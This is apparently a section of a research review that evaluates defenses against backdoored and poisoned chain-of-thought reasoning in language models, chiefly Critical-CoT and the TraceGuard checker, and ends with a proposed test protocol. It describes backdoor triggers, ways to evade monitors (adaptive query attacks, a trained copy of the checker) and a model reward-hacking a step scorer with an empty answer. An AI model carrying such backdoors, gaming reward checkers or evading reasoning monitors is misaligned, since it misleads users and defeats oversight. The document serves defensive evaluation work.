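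It probably catches BadChain only because it also compares two answers. In the bookshop problem, $42 is consistent with the step 20 × 2.1 = 42, but the user's worked example may steer the model back to $20, which differs from the original answer. An attacker who knew this would look for a backdoor that produces the same wrong answer both times. Li and colleagues followed BadChain's method and don't describe such a search.

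### Shuffling the worked examples

Xiang and colleagues tried two scrambling defenses against BadChain, Shuffle, which reorders the steps, and Shuffle++, which mixes up all the words. They concluded that neither was effective, mainly because of the lost accuracy. That loss depends on the task, though. Shuffle++ made GPT-4 much worse at grade-school arithmetic, but on two sets of commonsense questions it cut attack success from over 99% to 5.3% and 0.7%, and accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points. GPT-4 presumably needs little help from worked examples to answer such questions.

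Both defenses require the defender to control the prompt, and they can't remove a backdoor from a model's weights. Xiang and colleagues tested them against BadChain with one trigger and did not adapt the attack to either defense. An attacker who expected shuffling would look for a backdoor that doesn't depend on the order of the steps.

### Rewarding the model for marking bad steps

*Thought Purity* (Xue, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trains the model instead of changing its prompt. It uses reinforcement learning on data that imitates BadChain, with a warning tag at the start of each poisoned trace and another pair of tags around the bad step. The model earns one reward for a correct answer in the right format and another for using the tags properly. In the bookshop problem, the model should warn the user, mark 20 × 2.1 = 42 as harmful and answer $20.

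The attacker again controls only the prompt. Xue and colleagues tested three models with 8 billion weights on four datasets, using BadChain and its usual trigger, "@_@". In nine of the twelve combinations, attack success fell by less than six percentage points, and in one it rose. On grade-school arithmetic, for example, the rate for Alibaba's Qwen3 fell from 62.8% to 58.9%. The best result was a drop from 68.5% to 22.8% for a Llama model on one set of commonsense questions. Xue and colleagues call the overall reduction significant, but also write that small changes in the training settings can alter the results, so some of these differences may be noise.

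Thought Purity reports no attack designed against its own defense. An adaptive attacker hardly needs one, because the old attack still succeeds about half the time on average.

Rewarding only correct answers often made the models easier to attack. For Qwen3 on grade-school arithmetic, it raised the attack success rate to 72.9%. This fits the earlier finding that BadChain works best on capable models, and it means defenders can't rely on better reasoning alone to stop the attack.

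### How Critical-CoT works

*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) considers two attackers. One puts poisoned worked examples in the prompt, as in BadChain. The other trains a backdoor into the weights before the defender receives the model. The defender can train the model further but doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger is or what the backdoor does. The defender also can't change users' prompts.

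To make the training data for the first kind of attack, Truong and Le do the following:

1. They take a solved problem, insert a trigger into the question and add a bad step to the solution, such as multiplying the result by a random number.
2. They put the same trigger in a second question and combine the two into a poisoned prompt.
3. They warn a clean model that the example may be poisoned. They ask it to identify any unjustified step and the trigger, and then to solve the second question normally.
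4. They store the poisoned prompt with the clean model's response but leave out the warning.

The protected model therefore learns to respond as if someone had warned it. For backdoors in the weights, the training examples are simpler. Half have a trigger at a random place in the question and a response that points out the odd phrase and ignores it. The other half have no trigger. Truong and Le use about 50 triggers of three types: strings of characters, unusual phrases, and ordinary phrases such as "What do you think?". About 1,000 examples were enough, and adding more brought little improvement.

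The first training stage is supervised, which means that the model learns to reproduce the stored responses. It minimizes:

loss = error on poisoned prompts + λ × error on clean prompts

where λ sets how much the clean prompts count. After this stage alone, the model is too suspicious. The second stage, called direct preference optimization, therefore shows it pairs of responses. For a poisoned prompt, the preferred response identifies the backdoor and the rejected one follows it. For a clean prompt, the preferred response is a normal answer and the rejected one is a false alarm. This stage minimizes:

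loss = −log σ(β × (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

Δ⁺ is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability of giving the preferred response to a frozen reference model's probability of giving it, and Δ⁻ is the same for the rejected response. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. Suppose β is 1 and the model is now twice as likely as the reference to give the preferred response and half as likely to give the rejected one. Then Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ is log 4, σ maps this to 0.8, and the loss is about 0.22, compared with 0.69 if the model still matched the reference.

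The table shows what each stage contributes. The figures appear to be for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on grade-school arithmetic.

| Training | Triggers identified | Correct answers under attack | Correct answers on clean questions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.7% | 93.9% | 0% |
| Supervised stage only | 90.5% | 87.9% | 76.5% | 13.4% |
| Preference stage only | 12.6% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 0.3% |
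| Both stages | 98.9% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 1.0% |

Truong and Le write that the preference stage alone gives the model too little defensive knowledge, but a model trained with only that stage answered correctly under attack almost as often as the fully trained one. It identified only about one trigger in eight, so a model can evidently stop following planted steps without pointing them out. It may have just learned to avoid steps like those in the rejected responses, and that habit might not extend to other kinds of steps.

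### From above 80% to below 1%

Truong and Le presented the defense in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They tested GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2 on two mathematics datasets and one of commonsense questions. Without a defense, BadChain made the models include the bad step in 82% to 87% of responses. Critical-CoT cut that rate to below 0.8% on every model and dataset. For backdoors in the weights, it cut the rate from 84–99% to below 0.7%.

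A language model judged whether each response contained the bad step, so these rates could include grading errors. But such errors are unlikely to explain the improvement, because Truong and Le also compared the final answers with the ones the attacker wanted, and at most 0.22% matched.

The defense did not always restore the model's ability to solve problems. After an attack through the weights, the defended GPT-OSS answered only 72.4% of triggered grade-school problems correctly. Most of that loss came from the attacker's training, since the backdoored model solved only 74.4% of clean problems before the defense.

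An example that Truong and Le present as a success shows another reason to check the final answer. The question asks what someone who didn't need a servant was not, and the sensible choice is "rich person". The defended model identifies the backdoor, which shifts answers to the next option in the list, but still chooses that next option, "hired help". This may be an ordinary mistake, and such cases seem to be rare, but a test that counted only detections would score it as a success.

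Truong and Le also compared Critical-CoT with five other defenses on GPT-OSS. The ranges cover the three datasets.

| Defense | Responses with the bad step | Accuracy on clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% to 90.4% | 88.1% to 93.9% |
| Further training on clean data | 89.2% to 92.6% | 89.6% to 96.5% |
| ONION | 63.8% to 64.8% | 82.3% to 87.9% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 60.3% to 64.2% | 84.3% to 88.2% |
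| Shuffle | 32.6% to 38.2% | 50.3% to 75.3% |
| Shuffle++ | 2.2% to 5.6% | 20.6% to 46.3% |
| Critical-CoT | 0.40% to 0.72% | 86.8% to 91.7% |

ONION, which removes odd words, and Chain-of-Scrutiny both left attack success at 60% to 65%. Truong and Le explain that Chain-of-Scrutiny fails because BadChain's answer matches its reasoning. However, in the failure they show, they ask the model only about contradictions, and the worked example that the user is supposed to supply is poisoned. Li and colleagues also compare the new answer with the original and have the defender add a clean example. If Truong and Le tested Chain-of-Scrutiny this way throughout, their comparison probably underrates it.

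The figures for Shuffle++ also look worse here, where accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, than in the original tests, where it fell by 4 on the same commonsense questions with GPT-4. The models differ, and Truong and Le may also have tested a different version, since they describe the method as shuffling responses. They left Thought Purity out of the comparison, although they criticize it for not covering backdoors in the weights.

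### Applying the testing rules

None of the four groups reports an attack developed specifically to defeat its finished defense.

| Defense | What the attacker can change | Attacks tested | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Prompt | Three older kinds of trigger, and BadChain | None reported; BadChain came first |
| Shuffle and Shuffle++ | Prompt | BadChain | None reported |
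| Thought Purity | Prompt | BadChain | None reported |
| Critical-CoT | Prompt or weights | BadChain, and a modified version of BALD, an attack on the weights | None reported |

Critical-CoT, like Meta-SecAlign, trains on stored attacks. Meta-SecAlign did well on a static test but failed against an adaptive search. Critical-CoT may be much stronger, but an attack success rate below 1% can't establish that when the test attacks resemble its training data.

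It is also unclear whether the test triggers were new. In the method section of the preprint, Truong and Le give "@_@" and "In arcane parlance" as examples from the training set. In the experiments section, they test the model on the same two triggers but describe them as unseen and distinct from those in training. They may have removed the two before training, or they may have meant the examples only to illustrate the types of trigger. The list of triggers used in training would settle the question. If it includes these two, the main results show that the model can reject triggers it has already seen.

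A separate test with the phrase "In your opinion" is more informative, since the method section doesn't list it among its examples. The defended GPT-OSS included the bad step in only 0.45% of responses. Still, the phrase closely resembles "What do you think?", which is on the list.

### Transfer to other datasets and tasks

Truong and Le tested the defense on questions unlike those in its training. When they trained it on grade-school arithmetic and tested it on competition mathematics, or the reverse, the models identified at least 94.8% of the bad steps.

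They then switched between arithmetic questions, where the backdoor multiplied the result, and multiple-choice commonsense questions, where it moved the answer to the next letter. The models still identified 89.9% to 96.6% of the bad steps, and GPT-OSS and Qwen3 answered 86% to 89% of the questions correctly under attack. This is good evidence that the models learned to do more than distrust multiplication.

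However, the triggers came from the same three types throughout. The number of bad steps a model identifies is also measured only for attacks through the prompt, so these tests seem to leave out backdoors in the weights. In the examples that Truong and Le print, the bad step usually mentions the trigger, as in a step that begins "In arcane parlance" and then multiplies the result. A model could learn to notice that link, whatever the subject of the question.

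### What an adaptive test should challenge

Critical-CoT assumes that the trigger will look out of place in the question. Truong and Le acknowledge that they designed it mainly for abnormal triggers and did not study triggers such as a topic or the user's intention. They note that most existing attacks on reasoning use explicit triggers. But some attacks don't put an odd phrase in the question for the model to find. DarkMind can use as its trigger an ordinary minus sign that appears only in the model's own reasoning, and Thought-Transfer changes what a model says about a chosen subject.

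The defense also depends on the bad step looking unjustified. ShadowCoT includes a reason for its bad step, which could make the step harder to reject. MirageBackdoor, a backdoor built by Zeng and colleagues, has no bad step, only a wrong answer. Truong and Le did not test the defense against either attack.

Critical-CoT also relies on the model being able to safely ignore whatever it finds suspicious. Truong and Le argue that false alarms do little harm because the ignored phrases don't affect the answer. That is true of "In your opinion" in an arithmetic problem, but not of a user's request to round every price up to the next $10. Critical-CoT raised false alarms on about 1% of clean questions, but those questions came from standard datasets. A fair test would include unusual instructions that the user wants the model to follow, because otherwise a model could do well by ignoring every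 unusual instruction.

An attacker who controls the prompt can study the defended model before choosing an attack. The model's warnings would help by showing which planted steps it detected. An adaptive test could therefore use the same kind of search that broke other language-model defenses, favoring prompts that produce the wrong answer without a warning.

An attacker who supplies the weights can test backdoored models against Critical-CoT and release one whose backdoor survives. Some of the backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted survived other safety training. Critical-CoT needs only about 1,000 examples, so an attacker could repeat it many times on models of the size that Truong and Le tested.

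## Can a separate checker catch poisoned reasoning?

A separate checker can catch most poisoned reasoning that isn't tailored to evade it, but attackers who can test the checker get past it much more often. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe one such checker, a small language model that reads another model's reasoning and flags any step that doesn't follow. Unlike the developers of Critical-CoT, the team attacked its finished defense, in 3,600 runs of 20 queries each. Attackers succeeded in 26.7% to 37.9% of runs against the trained checkers and in 80% to 88% against the same kinds of model without the training.

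### A label for every step

TraceGuard treats the model that answers the user as untrusted. The checker receives the question, the reasoning trace and the answer, and labels each step "supported" or "unsupported". A step is supported if it follows from the question and the earlier steps. A step that relies on an unsupported one is unsupported too. For the bookshop problem with BadChain's extra step, the correct labels are:

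| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | Supported | The shop sells four books at $6 |
| 24 − 4 = 20 | Supported | The shop refunds $4 |
| 20 × 2.1 = 42 | Unsupported | Nothing in the question calls for it |
| The answer is $42 | Unsupported | It relies on the multiplication |

The checker then gives an overall verdict, "benign" or "backdoor". It doesn't have to find the trigger, which helps with backdoors like DarkMind, whose trigger may never appear in the question. (Some of the same researchers built DarkMind.) Under the threat model, the attacker also can't change the checker's weights or training data, so a backdoor in the main model doesn't affect the checker.

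The checker's labels depend only on whether the reasoning is logically supported, so it would label both an accidental arithmetic error and a planted one as a backdoor. This hardly matters to a user who wants a correct answer, but someone investigating a suspect model would still have to find out whether the errors depend on a trigger.

### Rewards for finding the faulty step

Training has two stages. In the first, the checker learns from traces whose steps already have the right labels. It minimizes:

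loss = −(sum over steps t of log P(step t and its label | question, earlier steps and labels))

This training teaches the checker to label a reasoning trace one step at a time. But the checker can also lower its loss by linking certain phrases to certain labels, without following the argument.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to discourage such shortcuts. The checker writes several complete reports on the same trace, a program scores them, and training makes the reports that beat the group's average more likely. With the weights in the paper's appendix, the score is:

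reward = format + verdict + 2 × steps + consistency

The format part rewards a report that a program can read, the verdict part rewards the right overall verdict, and the consistency part penalizes a verdict that contradicts the labels. The part for steps counts most:

steps = a × (faulty steps found) − b × (faulty steps missed) − c × (sound steps flagged)

Guo and colleagues set b and c to 2. If a is 1, a report on the bookshop trace that flags both unsupported steps scores 2 for this part. One that flags only the multiplication scores 1 − 2 = −1. One that flags all four steps scores 2 − 4 = −2, so guessing that everything is wrong is penalized.

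The training data for this stage includes pairs of traces that answer the same question in a similar style and at a similar length, but only one trace in each pair contains a logical error. This makes wording a less useful clue. The appendix is inconsistent about some settings, such as the number of reports the checker writes per trace (64 in the text, 8 in the table), so anyone repeating the work should rely on the released configuration files.

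### Minerva's stamps

One of the team's examples shows what can go wrong after the first stage. Lizette has 813 stamps, 125 more than Minerva, so Minerva has 688. The faulty trace adds 125 instead of subtracting it and gets 938. The table shows how a checker with only supervised training scored each step. A negative score means "supported", and a more negative score means more confidence.

| Step | Checker's score | Correct label |
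|---|---|---|
| Lizette has 813 stamps | −12.38 | Supported |
| 813 = Minerva's stamps + 125 | −10.27 | Supported |
| Using Lizette's total as the base, Minerva has 813 + 125 | −1.35 | Unsupported |
| Minerva has 938 | −10.56 | Unsupported |

The checker accepted all four steps. Guo and colleagues attribute its mistake on the third step to the harmless-sounding phrase about Lizette's total, a problem they call lexical overfitting. The score of −1.35 suggests that the checker came close to detecting the error. The fourth step is more worrying because the checker accepted it with confidence. The sum is correct, but the checker evidently didn't account for the faulty step it came from. The team reports that after reinforcement learning, the checker relied less on the phrase and more on the relation between the two numbers.

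A checker might still learn a different shortcut, which is to treat the word "assume" as a warning sign. The faulty step begins with that word in two other poisoned traces that Guo and colleagues print. The checker could do well on such traces this way, but an attacker could get past it by leaving the word out. Testing the checker on sound traces that contain "assume" and faulty ones that don't would show whether it has learned this shortcut.

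### Results on fixed traces

The team published two versions of the paper. The first reports results on 334 stored traces, with three kinds of poisoned reasoning:

- With a planted rule, a phrase in the prompt makes the model add an arbitrary step, as in BadChain.
- With a latent trigger, the question looks normal and the bad step appears during the reasoning, as in DarkMind.
- In a post-hoc rationalization, the model starts from the attacker's answer and invents reasons for it. One question asks where to keep paper files that you are working on. The trace assumes that people scan such files, and so it chooses "computers" over "desk".

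The detection score is strict. A poisoned trace counts as caught only if the checker's verdict is "backdoor" and it also labels the faulty step as unsupported. The score is then the usual F1 measure:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

Suppose a checker flags 95 of 100 poisoned traces but blames the wrong step in ten of them. If it raised no false alarms and every flag counted, it would score 97.4%. The strict rule counts those ten as misses, which lowers the score to 91.9%. This rule is good because it gives no credit for lucky guesses.

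| Checker | Planted rule | Latent trigger | Post-hoc rationalization | Harmless traces passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 73.5% | 56.9% | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with Chain-of-Scrutiny | 92.4% | 77.4% | 51.1% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with TraceGuard | 99.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B with TraceGuard | 71.2% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 67.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with TraceGuard | 99.8% | 94.9% | 92.2% | 72.3% |
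| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 100% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.4% |

Training greatly improved Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The untrained version flagged more than 92% of harmless traces, so its flags carried little information. After the supervised stage alone, it already scored 99.3% on planted rules, but only 78.9% on latent triggers and 72.8% on rationalizations. Reinforcement learning contributed much of the improvement on these harder traces.

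The other two trained models did much worse. The larger one, GPT-OSS-20B, still falsely flagged more than a quarter of harmless traces. If one trace in 1,000 is poisoned, it would flag about 277 harmless traces for each poisoned one. Even the trained Qwen3-4B would flag about 31. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, did best with only instructions, but it had an advantage because it had also written the traces.

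Some of the poisoned traces contain obvious signs of poisoning that an attacker trying to avoid detection would leave out. The trace about paper files begins with a plan to aim for answer E and then justify it. Another calculates that a project takes 7.5 days, then "rounds" this up to 12 because 12 is one of the options.

### Unseen attacks and unfamiliar subjects

In the first version, Guo and colleagues say that the supervised examples contained only latent triggers, and that planted rules and rationalizations were outside the training distribution. The trained Qwen3-4B scored higher on both than on latent triggers, which would be excellent transfer if both were new to the finished checker. It is unclear how new they were, because the method section describes a training collection balanced across all the kinds of trace.

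The checker seems to transfer more reliably to traces written by other models. It scored between 93.8% and 100% on poisoned traces from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It did best on DeepSeek-R1's traces, perhaps because that model spells out more of its steps, leaving fewer gaps in which to hide an error.

The first version of the paper reported scores of 92.7% and 88.6% on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, and presented it as a new domain, but the reinforcement-learning data also included CLUTRR problems. The revised version has a cleaner test, in which Qwen3-4B lost 48.4 points on symbolic tasks when it was trained only on commonsense problems. The checker therefore didn't learn a general ability to tell whether one step follows from another. A company that wants to check legal or medical reasoning should assume that it needs training examples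 from that field, and should test the checker there before relying on it.

### Twenty queries

The first version also included an adaptive test using PAIR, a method in which a language model rewrites an attack after each response. Over 50 rounds, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 63% against an untrained checker but leveled off at 22% against the trained Qwen3-4B. Guo and colleagues took this plateau as a sign that the trained checker had learned what makes an argument valid.

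The 3,600 runs come from the revised paper. Attackers had fewer queries than before and saw only the verdict, yet they succeeded more often, in 26.7% to 37.9% of runs. The models and traces also changed, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable. Still, the newer result is a reason to doubt that the earlier plateau marked a limit on attackers in general, since it showed only that one attack had stopped improving.

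The newer test follows the rules from earlier research in several ways. The attackers worked against the finished checker. The team also ran the same attacks on base models, where they succeeded at least 80% of the time, which shows that the attacks work on a weak checker. A run counted as a success only if the trace kept its logical violation and the checker called it benign, so an attacker couldn't win by correcting the error.

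A separate checker is useful, but its results are far from reassuring. On the stored traces, the best small checker missed at most about one in ten poisoned traces. With 20 queries, attackers got past the trained checkers about a third of the time. An attacker who supplies the main model's weights can do better than these averages by collecting the traces that succeed and training the model to write more like them.

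It is fair to assume that an attacker sees only the verdict if a firewall just blocks answers. But one of TraceGuard's selling points is that it also shows where the reasoning went wrong. If a company passes these step labels on to users, an attacker learns which step to reword. The company could prevent this by showing the labels only to its own staff.

### Why did the white-box attack do worse?

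Guo and colleagues also gave an attacker gradient access to checkers based on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The attacker used GCG, the best-known gradient-based attack on language models, to add 16 or 32 tokens to the end of each trace.

| Attack | Success against base models | Success against trained checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, 20 queries | 80% to 88% | 26.7% to 37.9% |
| White-box, 16 or 32 added tokens | 34.4% to 47.8% | 1.1% to 2.2% |

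The white-box test had 720 attacks across four models and two lengths. If the team divided them evenly, each combination of model and length had 90 attacks, so 1.1% is one success and 2.2% is two.

The white-box gradient attack probably does worse than the black-box attack here because it can only add text after the faulty step, while the black-box attack can reword the trace. Such a gap is a common sign of a masked gradient, but the gradient attack was also much weaker against the base models, which had no special training that could have masked anything.

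The comparison therefore makes the white-box result weak evidence of robustness, though it doesn't prove gradient masking. The 1.1% and 2.2% figures describe one way of adding text, so we can infer little from them about an attacker who has the weights and can change the whole trace. Guo and colleagues present the figures as complementary evidence that the training makes attacks harder, but they support that claim only for attacks of this kind.

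A better test would let both attacks change the same words. The tester could also take a trace that got past the checker, undo one small edit, and see whether the gradient attack can recover the original. If the attack can't, even though a known success is one edit away, the failure comes from its search method.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) studied process reward models, which score the steps of a mathematical solution and help to train other models. A gradient search for 100 extra tokens raised the score that one small scorer gave to flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against another scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44. The paper concludes that this scorer resists such optimization entirely, but a search that lowers the score it is meant to raise may not be working.

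The team then used reinforcement learning to train a small model to maximize the same scorer's score. Within 100 steps, the score reached 1.0 and the model's accuracy fell to 0%. The model had learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that checks only for mistakes does not penalize it. TraceGuard must also evaluate the answer, which should help, but tests of it should include nearly empty traces.

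### Larger budgets

Twenty queries are very few compared with the 800 that Nasr and colleagues' search could use against prompt-injection defenses. Only a longer test can show whether further runs would get many more traces past the checker, or almost none because the successes all come from the same easy traces.

With thousands of queries, an attacker could also train a model on the checker's verdicts. An attack that succeeds in about 30% of runs would provide plenty of successes to train on. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, show how training can exploit a flaw in a checker. They trained a language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, in a setting where they could calculate exactly which facts had mattered. One flawed checker tested only whether the facts in the explanation were enough to determine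 the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones.

After 150 training steps, the flawed checker's score was 0.94, but the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. One explanation from late in training listed eight facts when only three mattered. Random checker errors weakened the training but gave the model no pattern to exploit. For a defender, a checker's average error rate therefore matters less than whether an attacker can exploit a pattern in its errors.

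Defenders can use the same process. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a game in which one model corrupts correct steps to fool a step checker, while the checker learns to recognize the corrupted steps. TraceGuard trains on stored traces, so training it this way would be a natural next step. This would resemble the adversarial training that held up for image classifiers, except that nobody can specify the full set of ways to reword an argument.

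### Should white-box access be out of scope?

Guo and colleagues say that white-box attacks are outside their threat model. But even if a company keeps a checker's weights on its own servers, an attacker can train a close copy without them, because the team has released its training data, step labels, training code and configuration files, and anyone can download the base models.

Training a copy of the checker would take little data or hardware. The original used 200 examples for the supervised stage and 800 for reinforcement learning, and the team did all its work on a single high-end AI chip. The copy would give the attacker gradients, step labels and unlimited queries. They could then send only their most promising traces to the real checker. This attack stays within the team's threat model, because the attacker never sees the real checker's weights.

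Reasoning traces that fool a copy of the checker might not fool the original. Attacks on a copy of one image detector transferred well to the original, but rewritten reasoning may not. A tester can easily measure this by training a second checker from the released material, attacking it with a large budget, and counting how many of the successful traces also get past the first checker.

Releasing the checker was the right decision because it lets outsiders test it. A company could train its own version on private examples, which would make copying harder and let the company replace a compromised checker fairly quickly. An attacker could still learn about that version by querying it. Any claim about the published method should therefore cover attackers with white-box access. A separate result for attackers with limited queries can describe what a company might expect in practice.

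### What the trace leaves out

No trace checker can examine computation that the model didn't write down. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that TraceGuard can't verify computation that the trace omits or misrepresents. Since traces are often unfaithful, a trace whose steps are all supported shows that a valid argument for the answer exists, but not that the model used it.

MirageBackdoor shows how far a model's answer can diverge from its written reasoning. During training, Zeng and colleagues had the model write an extra passage after its answer, assessing whether the trigger was present and whether the attack had worked. In normal use, the model stops before that passage, so a checker never sees the text that helped teach the backdoor. A checker that treats the answer as another reasoning step, as TraceGuard does in its printed examples, could in principle still catch the mismatch between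 the reasoning and the answer.

Other attacks produce reasoning with no logical error. A model that Thought-Transfer has trained to recommend a certain VPN can give reasonable arguments for it, and the bias is in which product it recommends. TraceGuard's threat model also excludes attacks that waste computing time by making a model reason at great length, since every redundant step may be valid.

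### A test protocol for reasoning-trace defenses

The following protocol applies to checkers like TraceGuard and, with small changes, to models trained to reject poisoned reasoning.

1. **Threat model.** State whether the attacker controls the prompt, the training data or the weights, and what counts as success, such as any wrong answer, one chosen answer or a biased recommendation. Name the attacks that the defense isn't meant to stop.
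2. **Attacker access.** Test an attacker who sees only whether the system blocked an answer, one who has trained a copy from everything published, and one who has the weights. Let each use all the methods of the weaker ones, and let all of them change the same parts of the prompt or trace.
3. **Budget curve.** Report success after 0, 1, 20, 100 and 1,000 queries, and continue until the curve levels off for more than one kind of attack. Publish the rule for choosing the starting traces. Suppose a checker misses 10 of 100 poisoned traces before any attack, and an attacker gets 27 of the other 90 past it. The attack success rate is 30% if the test starts only from traces that the checker catches, but 37% of all the traces get through.
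4. **Preserved attack goal.** Confirm that each reworded attack still does its job without the defense. *TraceGuard* (2026), an unrelated filter for poisoned image and text data that happens to share the name, shows why. Its developers adapted several attacks to the filter and retrained models on the unfiltered data. Two adapted attacks still worked more than 86% of the time there, but the filter caught all the poison. A third cut the share of poison caught from 100% to 12.67% and became slightly more effective than the original. People should also read a sample of the successes and failures.
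5. **False alarms.** Fix the checker's threshold before the attacks begin. Measure false alarms on real traces from the intended field, including detours, honest mistakes and unusual instructions that the user meant. Report how many harmless traces the checker flags for each poisoned one at a realistic rate of poisoning.
6. **Independent attackers.** Give the code, the trained checker and a prize to people who didn't build the defense. Include skilled people as well as several different AI agents, and publish the failed attempts.
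7. **A claim no wider than the result.** For TraceGuard, the evidence supports a claim like this: "Attackers who saw only the verdict and had 20 queries per run got past our trained checkers in 26.7% to 37.9% of runs, on the kinds of problem and attack we tested." It doesn't yet support a claim about attackers with a copy of the checker, a larger budget or a subject missing from the training data.
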